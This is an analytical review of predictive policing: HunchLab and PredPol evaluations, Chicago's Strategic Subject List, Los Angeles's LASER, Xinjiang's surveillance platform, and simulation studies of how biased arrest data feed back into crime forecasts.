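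In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested different ways for police to respond to crime forecasts. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four equal groups. The first policed as usual, without forecasts. In the second, officers heard at roll call which areas were at risk. The third also sent a marked police car to those areas, and the fourth sent an unmarked car. The forecasts came from HunchLab, PredPol's rival, which could take account of neighbourhood data such as household income, rents and vacant homes. None of the researchers had invested in the company that made HunchLab, but the team included a police analyst and the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrols. Each district had three 500-foot squares to patrol during an eight-hour shift. The experiment covered property crime for three months in 2015 and violent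 crime for another three months that winter.

Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the squares than districts without forecasts. The 95% interval ran from 73% fewer to 78% more, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or harm. The other two approaches made little difference to property crime. Violent crime was somewhat higher with marked cars and with roll-call briefings, but the counts were tiny and these differences could also be due to chance.

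The main difficulty was that so little crime happened in such small places. The five districts without forecasts had only 68 property crimes in the predicted areas in three months, so a 31% reduction there would have meant about 21 fewer crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues had also weakened the software by making it choose three squares even in quiet districts, and by letting it vary the squares slightly because officers in another city had complained of boredom. Even if the marked cars did reduce crime, the experiment can't show that HunchLab's choice of places was the reason, because no group sent a marked car to places chosen in some other way.

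*The effectiveness of big data-driven predictive policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024) reviewed 161 studies and sorted them by strength of evidence. According to the R Street Institute, only six met the strictest standard, which required random assignment, a field test of the forecasts and a check on whether crime had moved elsewhere. At the National Academies workshop, Lee recommended randomized trials for validating place-based models.

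### Plainfield

The news outlet The Markup judged PredPol much more harshly in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). By then the company had been renamed Geolitica and was about to close. The Markup compared the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 with crime reports. It left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. Of the remaining 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100, or less than half a percent, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

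Plainfield was in some ways a good place for the test, because its police said they never used the software to direct patrols and so could hardly have deterred the crimes it predicted. They had paid $20,500 for the first year. The Markup also made the boxes slightly larger, at 600 feet across, to allow for imprecise addresses. But the success rate depends heavily on how many predictions the software makes. In Plainfield it made about 80 a day, and the town had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in almost ten months. With 70 predictions for every crime, even if the software had predicted every crime, its success rate would have been only about 1.4%, unless several boxes covered the same crime.

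The match rate also depends on the size of the boxes and the length of the shifts. A box half as wide covers a quarter of the area and, other things being equal, will contain a quarter as many crimes. Shorter shifts also lower the match rate, although the law professor Andrew Ferguson complained to The Markup that Plainfield's shifts, at more than 11 hours, were already too long to be useful. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where the software predicted twice as much crime as the analyst, it placed about 4,700 boxes over 117 days and predicted 46 crimes, so about 99% of the boxes were failures by The Markup's measure.

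A fairer test compares the share of crimes that happened inside the boxes with the share expected by chance. The Markup found that the predictions matched 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. It described the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but didn't calculate how many crimes random predictions would have matched.

Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the software's boxes can be roughly compared with randomly placed ones. The software issued about 19 boxes a day for robbery and serious assault, each for just under half a day, so about nine were active at any moment. Each was 600 feet across, so together they covered at most 2% of the city, but 20 of the 139 robberies and serious assaults (14%) happened inside them. For burglary, the boxes covered at most 3.5% of the city, and 8 of 116 burglaries (7%) happened inside them. The software therefore did about seven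 times as well as random boxes for robbery and assault, and about twice as well for burglary, though the burglary result is based on only eight crimes.

Comparing the software with randomly placed boxes is a weak test, because crime clusters and officers know roughly where it does. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. A stronger test would compare how much reported crime fell in the software's boxes with how much fell in the same number of boxes, for the same shifts, placed where the most crime was reported in the previous year. Even that would only measure how well the software predicted reported crime, and more crime goes unreported in some neighbourhoods than in others.

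A forecast that beats chance can still be wrong nearly every time an officer acts on it. David Weisburd, the criminologist who reviewed the research on crime concentration, told The Markup that sending police to places where crimes don't occur can do harm. If the predicted crime doesn't happen in about 99 of every 100 boxes during a shift, being inside a box is very weak evidence against anyone. An officer who treated it as a reason to stop people would mostly stop people who had done nothing.

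## Scoring individuals in Chicago, Los Angeles and Xinjiang, 2011 to 2020

PredPol marked places and left officers to decide whom to stop there. From 2012, Chicago's police instead scored individuals by their estimated chance of becoming a "party to violence", as either shooter or victim. Los Angeles had started giving points to "chronic offenders" in 2011, and police in London and Pasco County, Florida, also kept lists of people they considered risks. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities used a far larger system to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, for investigation and often detention.

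The idea behind Chicago's list resembled the case for hot-spot patrols. Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist at Yale, had found that gun violence concentrates in small social networks as well as on a few streets, so people who know murder victims are at higher risk themselves. Police have no register of friendships, but they can infer some social ties from records of who was arrested together.

### The first Chicago list

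Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which officers called the "heat list". According to *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), the model estimated a person's risk of being murdered by counting their first-degree and second-degree links to murder victims. These links came from *co-arrests*, in which police arrest two people together. If police arrested Adam with Ben, and someone later murdered Ben, Adam has a first-degree link to a murder victim. If police arrested Adam with Carl, and Carl with Dan, and someone later murdered Dan, Adam has a second-degree link.

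The model counted each person's links over the past five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and the estimated risk rose more and more steeply with the number of links. For some people with many links, it estimated the odds of being murdered at thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues thought these extreme figures probably reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real risk, and the designers capped the score at "500+".

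Neither number reflected what the arrests were for, so an arrest at a dice game could create the same link as an arrest for armed robbery. The model didn't use race, but it could only link people whom police had arrested together, so heavy patrols in a neighbourhood could produce more links there.

The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each police district, plus everyone in the city who scored 500 or more. Staff at its operations centre then changed some of the names based on their own intelligence, before the list of 426 people went to district commanders on 26 March 2013.

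Robert McDaniel was on the Chicago police's "heat list". The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) recounts that he was making lunch at his grandmother's house in Austin, a largely Black neighbourhood on the West Side, when two uniformed officers arrived with several other people. He was in his early twenties and had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling, but never for violence. They told him that an algorithm had rated him more likely than 99.9% of Chicagoans to be involved in a shooting, but could not predict whether he would shoot someone or be shot. A social worker offered him help finding a job or mental health care, and the police warned him that they would be watching him.

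McDaniel says officers questioned his managers at the shop where he worked, and once had its safe opened, found a little marijuana and charged him with possession. Neighbours had seen the police visit him and leave without arresting him, and some concluded he was an informer. Gunmen shot him in the knee a few years later, and others shot him again in August 2020. He blames the list for both attacks. The Verge described surveillance video of the second shooting but could not confirm the first from police records, and the department would not comment on his case.

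Nobody can know whether the attacks would have happened without the visit. But McDaniel's explanation is plausible, because a public offer of help from the police can be dangerous where residents distrust them. Anyone who later checked the list against shooting records would count him as a correct prediction.

### RAND's evaluation of the pilot

Saunders and colleagues studied whether being on the list changed what happened to people over the following year. The department refused to choose the names at random, but many people with similar scores were left off the list because staff had altered it and some districts had few very high scorers. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 such people, all with at least one link to a murder victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in score, age, race and past arrests. After weighting, the group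 provided about as much information as 273 people would.

| Outcome within a year | Risk for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Could chance easily explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | Yes |
| Murder victim | 1.04 | Yes |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | Yes |

The list did not detectably protect anyone. After it came out, the city had about four fewer murders a month, but Saunders and colleagues found similar falls when they pretended it had started several months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list came out.

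The 2.88 figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group. Given its standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers tested five outcomes, the fifth of which combined the others. If the five tests were independent, there would be roughly a 6% chance of at least one result this strong by luck alone.

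Police told Saunders and colleagues that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, which could explain the extra shooting arrests. This fits the finding that extra police contact did not account for those arrests, although people on the list were about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form officers filled in after stopping someone. The researchers suggested that the list may have "improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". But they counted arrests, not convictions, so their data can't show whether officers caught people they would otherwise have missed or turned to familiar names.

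Police attention may have made some people on the list more violent. The researchers saw no sign of this in their interviews, but they could not rule it out because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

The police had taken a model of who was likely to be murdered and used it to look for shooters. Fortune (2016) quoted a commentator who called the result a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list".

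The pilot was also a poor test of whether prediction can prevent violence, because the department did hardly any prevention. Commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with the names. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at the department's crime-statistics meetings. Most districts told officers to visit the people on it, or to make contact if they noticed them. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences. Only one district, apparently McDaniel's, sent its commander with a charity representative to warn people and offer services. John Hollywood, one of the three RAND researchers, blamed the failure more on how the department carried out the programme than on the idea of predictive policing, according to Fortune.

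Even a well-run programme would have reached few of the people who were murdered. Three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago the following year were on the list. Those three were 0.7% of the 426 people listed, a murder rate about 230 times that of residents with no criminal record, but the other 423 were not murdered. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a false alarm matters much more when it leads to something invasive than when it leads to a cheap and harmless offer of help.

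### What later versions measured

The department answered RAND's criticism by saying it had already moved on to a better model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes six versions. The first five were versions of the Strategic Subject List. The sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, came into use in January 2019 and put people into risk tiers instead of giving them scores.

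Versions five and six tried to predict who would shoot or be shot over the next 18 months. By then the designers had replaced the count of co-arrests with facts from each person's own record:

- age at the latest arrest
- times the person had been the victim of a shooting
- times the person had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
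- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling
- drug arrests and gang affiliation (version five only).

The scores may still have used co-arrests in another form. View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* cites South Side Weekly's reporting that a second step adjusted a person's score using the records of his associates, including people arrested with him. That account is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's list, and the department would not publish the formula.

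In 2017, after a long legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times, the Chicago police released nearly 400,000 scores with the names removed. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used them to estimate how much each input counted. Age mattered most. Scores ran from 0 to 500, and each extra decade of age lowered them by about 40 points. Each assault or battery a person had suffered added about 34 points, and each arrest for a violent offence added about 15, so being ten years younger raised a score by nearly as much as three violent arrests. Gang membership, which police often blamed for the violence, added about four points.

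Brianna Posadas of Upturn, a research group in Washington, calculated that age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (2017), she argued that the department had spent millions of dollars to rediscover that people grow out of crime. This is a fair description of the list as a whole, but less so of the people with the highest scores, almost all of whom were young, so the other inputs must have done more to determine their ranking.

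The top scores did pick out people at high risk. The New York Times found that over a third of those who scored 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, and Miles Wernick, who led the design team, gave a similar figure for the top 400 over 18 months. The scores were based on records up to July 2016, so they already reflected some of that year's shootings. This raised the newspaper's figure, though the reporters judged the effect small. They also found that the top 1,400 people were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016. The police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the violence.

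A police spokesman said people "only really come on our radar" at scores of 250 and above. Posadas counted 287,404 people over that threshold, in a city with about 12,000 police officers.

### Race and the highest scores

The department emphasised that its model did not use race, sex or address. The Sun-Times analysed the released data and found that 85% of the people with the highest score were Black men. Of the 153 people at the top, 20 had never been arrested for a gun crime or a violent crime, according to the Associated Press' *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017). Black people made up about 52% of everyone with a score and about 30% of the city's population.

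Chicago's model scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, however trivial the charge, and many of the scores were low. Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of Black men in the city aged 20 to 29 had a score, compared with 23% of Latino men and 6% of white men of the same age. The magazine took this to mean that the police considered most young Black men to be at risk of violence, but the figures reflect who had been arrested, and the disparity was already present in the arrests before the model was applied.

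The 2013 pilot showed the same pattern. Black people made up 77% of those on the list and 77.5% of the much larger pool of arrestees with links to murder victims. Choosing the people with the most links barely changed the racial mix, so the disparity came from who was in the pool.

The 85% was not necessarily inaccurate. Roughly four in five of Chicago's murder victims in 2016 were Black, so a model that correctly identified the people most at risk of being shot would have given mostly Black people the highest scores. Police learn of nearly all murders and most shootings without searching for them, and the model gave a lot of weight to whether someone had already been a victim. The objection that the data reflected where officers had searched applied much more to the drug arrests in version five, but each arrest added only about five points.

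If 153 people are at high risk of being shot, the racial mix of the group is a poor reason to refuse them help. The stronger objection is that if officers then treat them as suspects, young Black men who have been shot or beaten up come under more suspicion because someone hurt them.

### Help or enforcement

City officials presented the list as a way to offer help. They explained in WTTW's *Chicago Police Use Algorithm to Predict, Combat Violence* that police and social workers would visit people near the top. Wernick told Chicago magazine that the original interest was in social services, and that nobody should use such a tool to arrest or harass people. Some people on the list were plainly in danger. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* describes Shaquon Thomas, a 19-year-old rapper with a score above 500, who survived one shooting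 and died in another in May 2015.

Visitors offered people services and always warned them about the sentences they could face. "We want to show them the carrot and the stick," said Christopher Mallette, who ran the city's violence reduction programme, in an interview preserved in the AI Incident Database. Under the department's rules, anyone arrested after such a visit would face the highest possible charges.

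In 2016, the programme attempted 1,024 visits, completed 558, and persuaded only 26 people to attend a meeting where social workers and others offered support, according to records cited by Chicago magazine. The magazine contrasted this with four gang raids over six months, in which police arrested 280 people with scores. That comparison is weaker than it looks because anyone with a recent arrest had a score, so most people caught in a gang raid would have had one whether or not it influenced the police. Still, the department put the number in its press releases while telling reporters that it did not use the list for enforcement.

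The list also left out some of the people it was supposed to protect. A person who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted. RAND's figures suggest that about a fifth of murder victims had no criminal history.

The inspector general's office found that the police used scores for much more than the visits. District commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for choosing people for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and the department also used scores in its gang strategy. The department had told officers to keep scores out of arrest reports, according to Posadas, but officers began including them in March 2015. Prosecutors and other outside agencies could read those reports.

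### The inspector general's findings

The Chicago Office of Inspector General published its review in January 2020, after the department had closed the programme. The office called the scores unreliable, mainly because they were out of date. Nobody had updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, although the department had promised daily recalculation in its description of the list. Someone who stayed out of trouble during that time kept the same score, and someone arrested for the first time had none. A small share of the records had obvious errors, such as criminal activity dated after the person's death.

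The only training material for commanders described version three, and two commanders didn't know of any formal training. One commander thought that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were. A commander with such a belief could easily have read a score as proof of gang membership. In fact, 16.3% of people with scores were confirmed gang members.

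All sworn officers could look up scores, and nobody monitored how they used them. The department gave the county sheriff access in 2015, sometimes sent prosecutors records that included defendants' scores, and at times told the mayor's office whether people involved in the previous day's shootings had scores. Senior staff nevertheless told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access.

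The review also criticised the use of arrests regardless of their outcome. An arrest for a violent offence raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charge or a jury acquitted him. The score could then lead to a visit, and the visit to harsher charges the next time police arrested him. The department could have made arrests a better proxy for offending by checking court records. The review recommended that any future model treat arrests with and without convictions differently.

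Federal grants paid $3.8 million for the programme. RAND evaluated version one, but nobody evaluated versions two to five. As late as August 2019, the department had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the university. The grant period ended on 30 September, and the department shut the programme down on 1 November. The Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020) described the shutdown as quiet. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, responded that the police should never have used the databases, given "a study showing them ineffective". That study covered only the pilot, so it is unknown whether the later, more accurate scores could have prevented shootings.

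Other researchers used a similar approach without the police visits. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) built a model from Chicago police data to find men at high risk of gun violence and refer them to READI Chicago, an experimental social service programme. This approach is closer to the original defence of the list, though it still depends on police records.

### LASER in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police scored individuals using arithmetic that an officer could do by hand. Their programme, Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), began in the Newton division in 2011 with federal funding, and combined patrols of violent areas with a list of chronic offenders. Its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes a tumour and spares the tissue around it.

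The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent time with the department for *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), recorded how analysts scored people:

| What the police knew about a person | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| Violent crime on record | 5 |
| Each recent police contact | 1 |

Analysts made bulletins showing the photographs, addresses and vehicles of the people with the most points, and officers looked for reasons to contact them. Unlike Chicago's formula, this one was easy to understand, and its faults were easy to see. For example, a man on probation whom police have labelled a gang member, and who has no record of guns or violence, starts with 10 points. If officers stop him 12 times and find nothing, he has 22. A man on parole with a handgun arrest, a violent record and three stops has 18. The first man ranks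 higher because officers have stopped him more often, and being on the list gives them a reason to stop him again.

Chicago's model used arrests, while LASER also gave points for stops and even for voluntary conversations, which officers can start without suspicion. The gang label was also a police judgement, often made without a criminal conviction. LASER's points therefore depended on officers' choices even more than Chicago's scores did.

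In March 2019 the Los Angeles police department's inspector general, whose review also covered PredPol, reported that 44% of the people labelled chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime. About half had no arrest for a gun crime. Divisions differed in how they chose people, and some did not rely on the points. According to The Verge, the review criticised officers for using inconsistent data to apply the label.

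LASER's supporters could cite studies that found falls in violent crime in Newton, but those studies assessed the list together with extra patrols, so they can't isolate the list's effect. The department suspended the chronic offender database in August 2018 after complaints from local activists, and the police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER in April 2019.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

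Chinese authorities introduced the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang around 2016, during a campaign they described as a fight against terrorism and extremism. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to enter data into the system and receive instructions from it. It reverse engineered the app with Cure53, a German security firm, and published the results as *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

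The platform combined records from checkpoints, cameras and devices that identify nearby phones with what officials learned on home visits. When something looked irregular, it prompted an officer to investigate a named person. The officer questioned that person, sometimes searched their phone, and entered the answers into the app. Judging from the app's code, many of the rules seemed to be simple conditions. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, or a household used an unusual amount of electricity, someone had to find out why.

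Much of the behaviour treated as suspicious was lawful and ordinary. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission or preached outside official mosques. Officials also took note of people who avoided their neighbours, stopped using a smartphone, often left by the back door or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Foreign messaging apps, such as WhatsApp, and software for getting around internet controls also raised suspicion.

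The app shows what officers recorded and what the system required them to do, but not everything the central software did with the information. Leaked government documents show some of the rest. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published several in November 2019 as the *China Cables*. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", the government's term for its detention camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. In another bulletin, officials told police to investigate about 40,000 users of Zapya, a file-sharing app popular for passing on religious material, among other things. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated and described the camps as voluntary vocational schools.

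In December 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed another leaked list, of more than 2,000 detainees from the Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Only about one in ten was detained for terrorism or extremism, even by the authorities' broad definitions. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because her sister had phoned her four times from abroad.

The Chicago and Xinjiang systems both gave officers a computer-generated reason to visit people who had done nothing, and critics sometimes discuss them as the same technology, but bias entered them at different points. Chicago's designers wanted to predict shootings and kept race out of the model. Racial disparity came in through the arrest data, and better records, such as court outcomes, could have reduced some of the error. In Xinjiang, the authorities chose religious practice, family abroad and ties within the community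 as signs of danger, in a region where these described much of Uyghur life. Those rules produced the disparity without any need for biased arrest data, and more accurate data would have helped police find more people who prayed or phoned their relatives.

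## How arrest data feed on themselves, 2016 to 2026

Chicago's police drew up their list from arrest records, and officers then recorded more stops of the people on it. The same feedback loop can occur in a neighbourhood if extra patrols produce extra records. Its strength depends on how many records come from patrols rather than from the public, though critics often treat the loop as a certainty. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, so the findings depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

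### Drug crime in Oakland

Much of this research began with Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), a test of PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because people report their own drug use in a national health survey, which gives an estimate that does not depend on the police. They applied the survey's results to a simulated population resembling Oakland's to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over the city.

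Drug users seemed to live all over Oakland, roughly in proportion to the population. But West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's aftershock model on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each square for extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. Lum and Isaac called the result "predicting future policing, not future crime". The algorithm reproduced a gap that was already in the records.

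In this first test, extra patrols had no effect on the records. For a second test, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime in every marked square and added those crimes to the data for the following days' forecasts. The predicted crime rate was then higher in the marked squares than elsewhere, and the gap kept growing. Even a department that began with accurate records would therefore make them less accurate by following the forecasts. But real officers might find much more or much less than the assumed 20%.

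Lum answered critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which provides statistics for human rights investigations. The most serious objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could check it against an independent measure. Their argument applied to any forecast trained on records that misstate where crime happens, and she thought any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same data.

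Other critics said that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum pointed out that the Oakland data also included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. She argued that reports could be unbiased while arrests were biased only if police knew about drug crime equally well everywhere but arrested people for it only in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

The Oakland estimates also assume that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledged in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). She defended the assumption by citing research that most drug use happens indoors, and by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. If people use or sell drugs outdoors more often in some neighbourhoods, the true gap between police records and drug crime is smaller than the study suggests, but this seems unlikely to account for a 200-fold difference.

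Lum's reply about PredPol describes the mechanism correctly but doesn't establish how large the effect would be for other crimes. More patrols could easily produce 20% more drug records, but not 20% more burglary records, because burglary records come mainly from victims' reports. The Oakland study is therefore strong evidence against forecasting drug crime from police records, but much weaker evidence about the burglary and car theft forecasts that PredPol sold.

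### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to work out why the loop occurs. In the model, a police department has one officer and two areas to patrol. It keeps an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in Area A and a black ball for each one in Area B. Each morning it draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back, so an area with 60% of the recorded crimes has a 60% chance of getting the day's patrol. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

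Suppose first that both areas have the same amount of crime, but the department starts with 30 recorded crimes in Area A and 10 in Area B because it used to patrol Area A more. Area A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With these numbers, the average share is 75%, and the share usually ends up between about 60% and 87%. The imbalance doesn't grow on average, but the department never discovers that the two areas have equal amounts of crime.

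The result is more extreme if crime rates differ even slightly. Say the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to Area A and 11% of visits to Area B. If Area A currently has a share *x* of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*))

When *x* is 50%, this is 47.6%, Area A's true share of the crime. But Area A now gets fewer patrols. Once its share of the balls has fallen to 47.6%, the chance of another red ball is only 45.2%. The formula gives a number below *x* for every split between 0 and 1, so Area A's share keeps falling towards zero. Area B has only 52% of the crime but ends up with all of the patrols, because its higher crime rate raises both how much crime the officer finds on each visit and how often he visits.

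This may take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, the urn will hold about 1.6 million before Area B typically gets 70% of the patrols. The shift is faster when the crime rates are further apart, or when the department discards old records so that new ones count for more. PredPol used only the past year's crimes in its Los Angeles trial.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data from the two areas of Oakland that had the most drug records. The first area had 609 records and the second had 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 57% of patrols. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the simulated department was sending every patrol to the first area within 1,000 days.

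### Adding reports from the public

Most police data also include crimes that the public reports, and these come from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that the crime rates are 10% in Area A and 20% in Area B, so Area A has one-third of the crime. The department gives reports and discoveries equal weight. If *x* is Area A's share of patrols, the average additions to the records each day are:

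| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Discoveries | 0.5 × 0.10 × *x* = 0.05*x* | 0.5 × 0.20 × (1 − *x*) = 0.10 − 0.10*x* |
| Total | 0.05 + 0.05*x* | 0.20 − 0.10*x* |

The patrols stop shifting when Area A's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

*x* = (0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.25 − 0.05*x*)

This simplifies to *x*² − 4*x* + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Area A therefore gets about 27% of the patrols, although it has 33% of the crime.

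Ensign and colleagues emphasised that reports do not remove the error. Reports do make it much smaller, since with discoveries alone Area A would eventually have got no patrols. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the same calculation gives each half the patrols, however lopsided the old records were. This is an important argument for software that relies mainly on victims' reports, as long as those reports are accurate.

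### Discarding records to correct for patrols

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a way to break the loop. When an officer discovers a crime, the department discards the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to that area. If Area A gets 75% of the patrols and has 30 drug arrests, the department discards three-quarters of them and keeps 7.5 on average. If Area B gets the other 25% and has 10 arrests, it discards a quarter and also keeps 7.5 on average. The remaining records correctly show that drug crime is equally common in both areas.

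In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the department would keep records from the two areas in a ratio of 10 to 11 however it divided its patrols, so Area A's share of patrols would settle at about 48%. Dividing each area's discoveries by its patrol time would have much the same effect without discarding data. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they have interviewed some groups more heavily than others.

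The filter changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's model, again with Oakland data. In one comparison, the model divided patrols between the area with 609 drug records and a randomly chosen area with only 7, but the right split based on estimated drug use was 61% to 39%. In 300 simulated years without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the right split. With the filter, they stayed around it but were still noisy.

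To use the filter, a department must know which crimes its officers discovered and how much time they spent in each area. The patrol figures may be poor, as they were in Los Angeles. Officers must also look for crime in the same way everywhere. If they search twice as many people per hour in Area A, the filter will count the extra arrests as extra crime. Finally, reports from the public must reflect how much crime each area has. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that reporting varies by place and type of crime, and that the filter might not work because of this.

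A later simulation suggests that a department without the filter could reduce unfairness by sending some patrols to places with low forecasts. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, simulated a model like PredPol's under 105 combinations of assumptions. On average, their measure of unfairness in how the model allocated hot spots to districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes outside the hot spots that police learned about explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, compared with about 5% for the share they learned about inside them. But the fairer configurations discovered fewer crimes in total, and *FairSense* did not check any of these results against a real police force.

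### Records of unlawful policing

The assumption that officers look for crime in the same way everywhere is least plausible where they have broken the law. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) uses the term "dirty data" for police records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices. These include arrests in which officers planted evidence and crime figures that commanders manipulated to look better. Courts often order police forces to change such practices, but the orders rarely deal with the records those practices have already produced.

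Richardson and colleagues studied 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive tools around the time investigators or courts found unlawful or biased policing there. In nine, the software had access to records from the period of misconduct. The researchers considered the evidence strongest in Chicago, where the Strategic Subject List used arrests directly and federal investigators had found that unconstitutional policing disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents.

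In New Orleans, federal investigators found unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and racial disparities in youth arrests too large to reflect offending alone. From 2012 to 2018 the city had a contract with Palantir, a data analysis company whose system used police reports and the cards officers filled in after stopping people. Richardson and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had cleaned the data first. According to city documents, the people the system identified were mostly young Black men, the group police had targeted. But the documents were also describing people involved in murders and shootings, and Richardson and colleagues accepted that the match could have other explanations.

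The link between unlawful policing records and predictive software is weakest in Maricopa County, Arizona. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers. The office had no known predictive system, but the city of Mesa, which shared data with it, signed a contract with PredPol in 2016. Nobody has shown that Mesa passed the sheriff's records to the company.

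The study shows that tainted records were available to the software. It doesn't show how much they changed any forecast, and unlawful traffic stops would have no direct effect on a model that used only burglary reports. Richardson and colleagues replied that leaving out drug and traffic offences is not enough, because officers also decide what to record as a crime and how seriously to classify it. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and nobody discovered this until 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol. It is unknown whether the company used those records.

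Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, argued that researchers should learn to correct biased police data "rather than rejecting such data out of hand". *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which he tested how much bias would change the model's estimates. He had to remove a substantial share of crimes from the data, as if officers had downgraded them, before the estimates changed noticeably, but adding 10% was enough. Some misrecording might therefore have little effect on PredPol's model, but Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would produce a 20% increase in recorded crime.

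### When victims report at different rates

Federal investigators in Maricopa County also concluded that the sheriff's conduct had made victims and witnesses less willing to report crime. Unlawful policing can therefore distort a forecast even if the vendor excludes all arrest data.

Suppose that both areas in the urn model have a crime rate of 10%, but residents of Area A report crimes half as often as residents of Area B. If the model weights reports and officers' discoveries equally, Area A eventually gets one-third of the patrols, although half of the crime happens there. Its share would be the same if the model used only reports. Discoveries don't correct the error because officers make them in proportion to the patrols in each area, which the reports have already skewed.

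Akpinar and colleagues found the same kind of error when they simulated crime in Bogotá without arrests or feedback from patrols. In their scaled-down simulation, the model marked a square as a hot spot at 0.73 expected crimes a day in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims went to the police, and at 0.27 in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime to be marked. A much simpler model, which used a weighted average of past crimes in each square, made similar errors, so the aftershock formula was not the cause.

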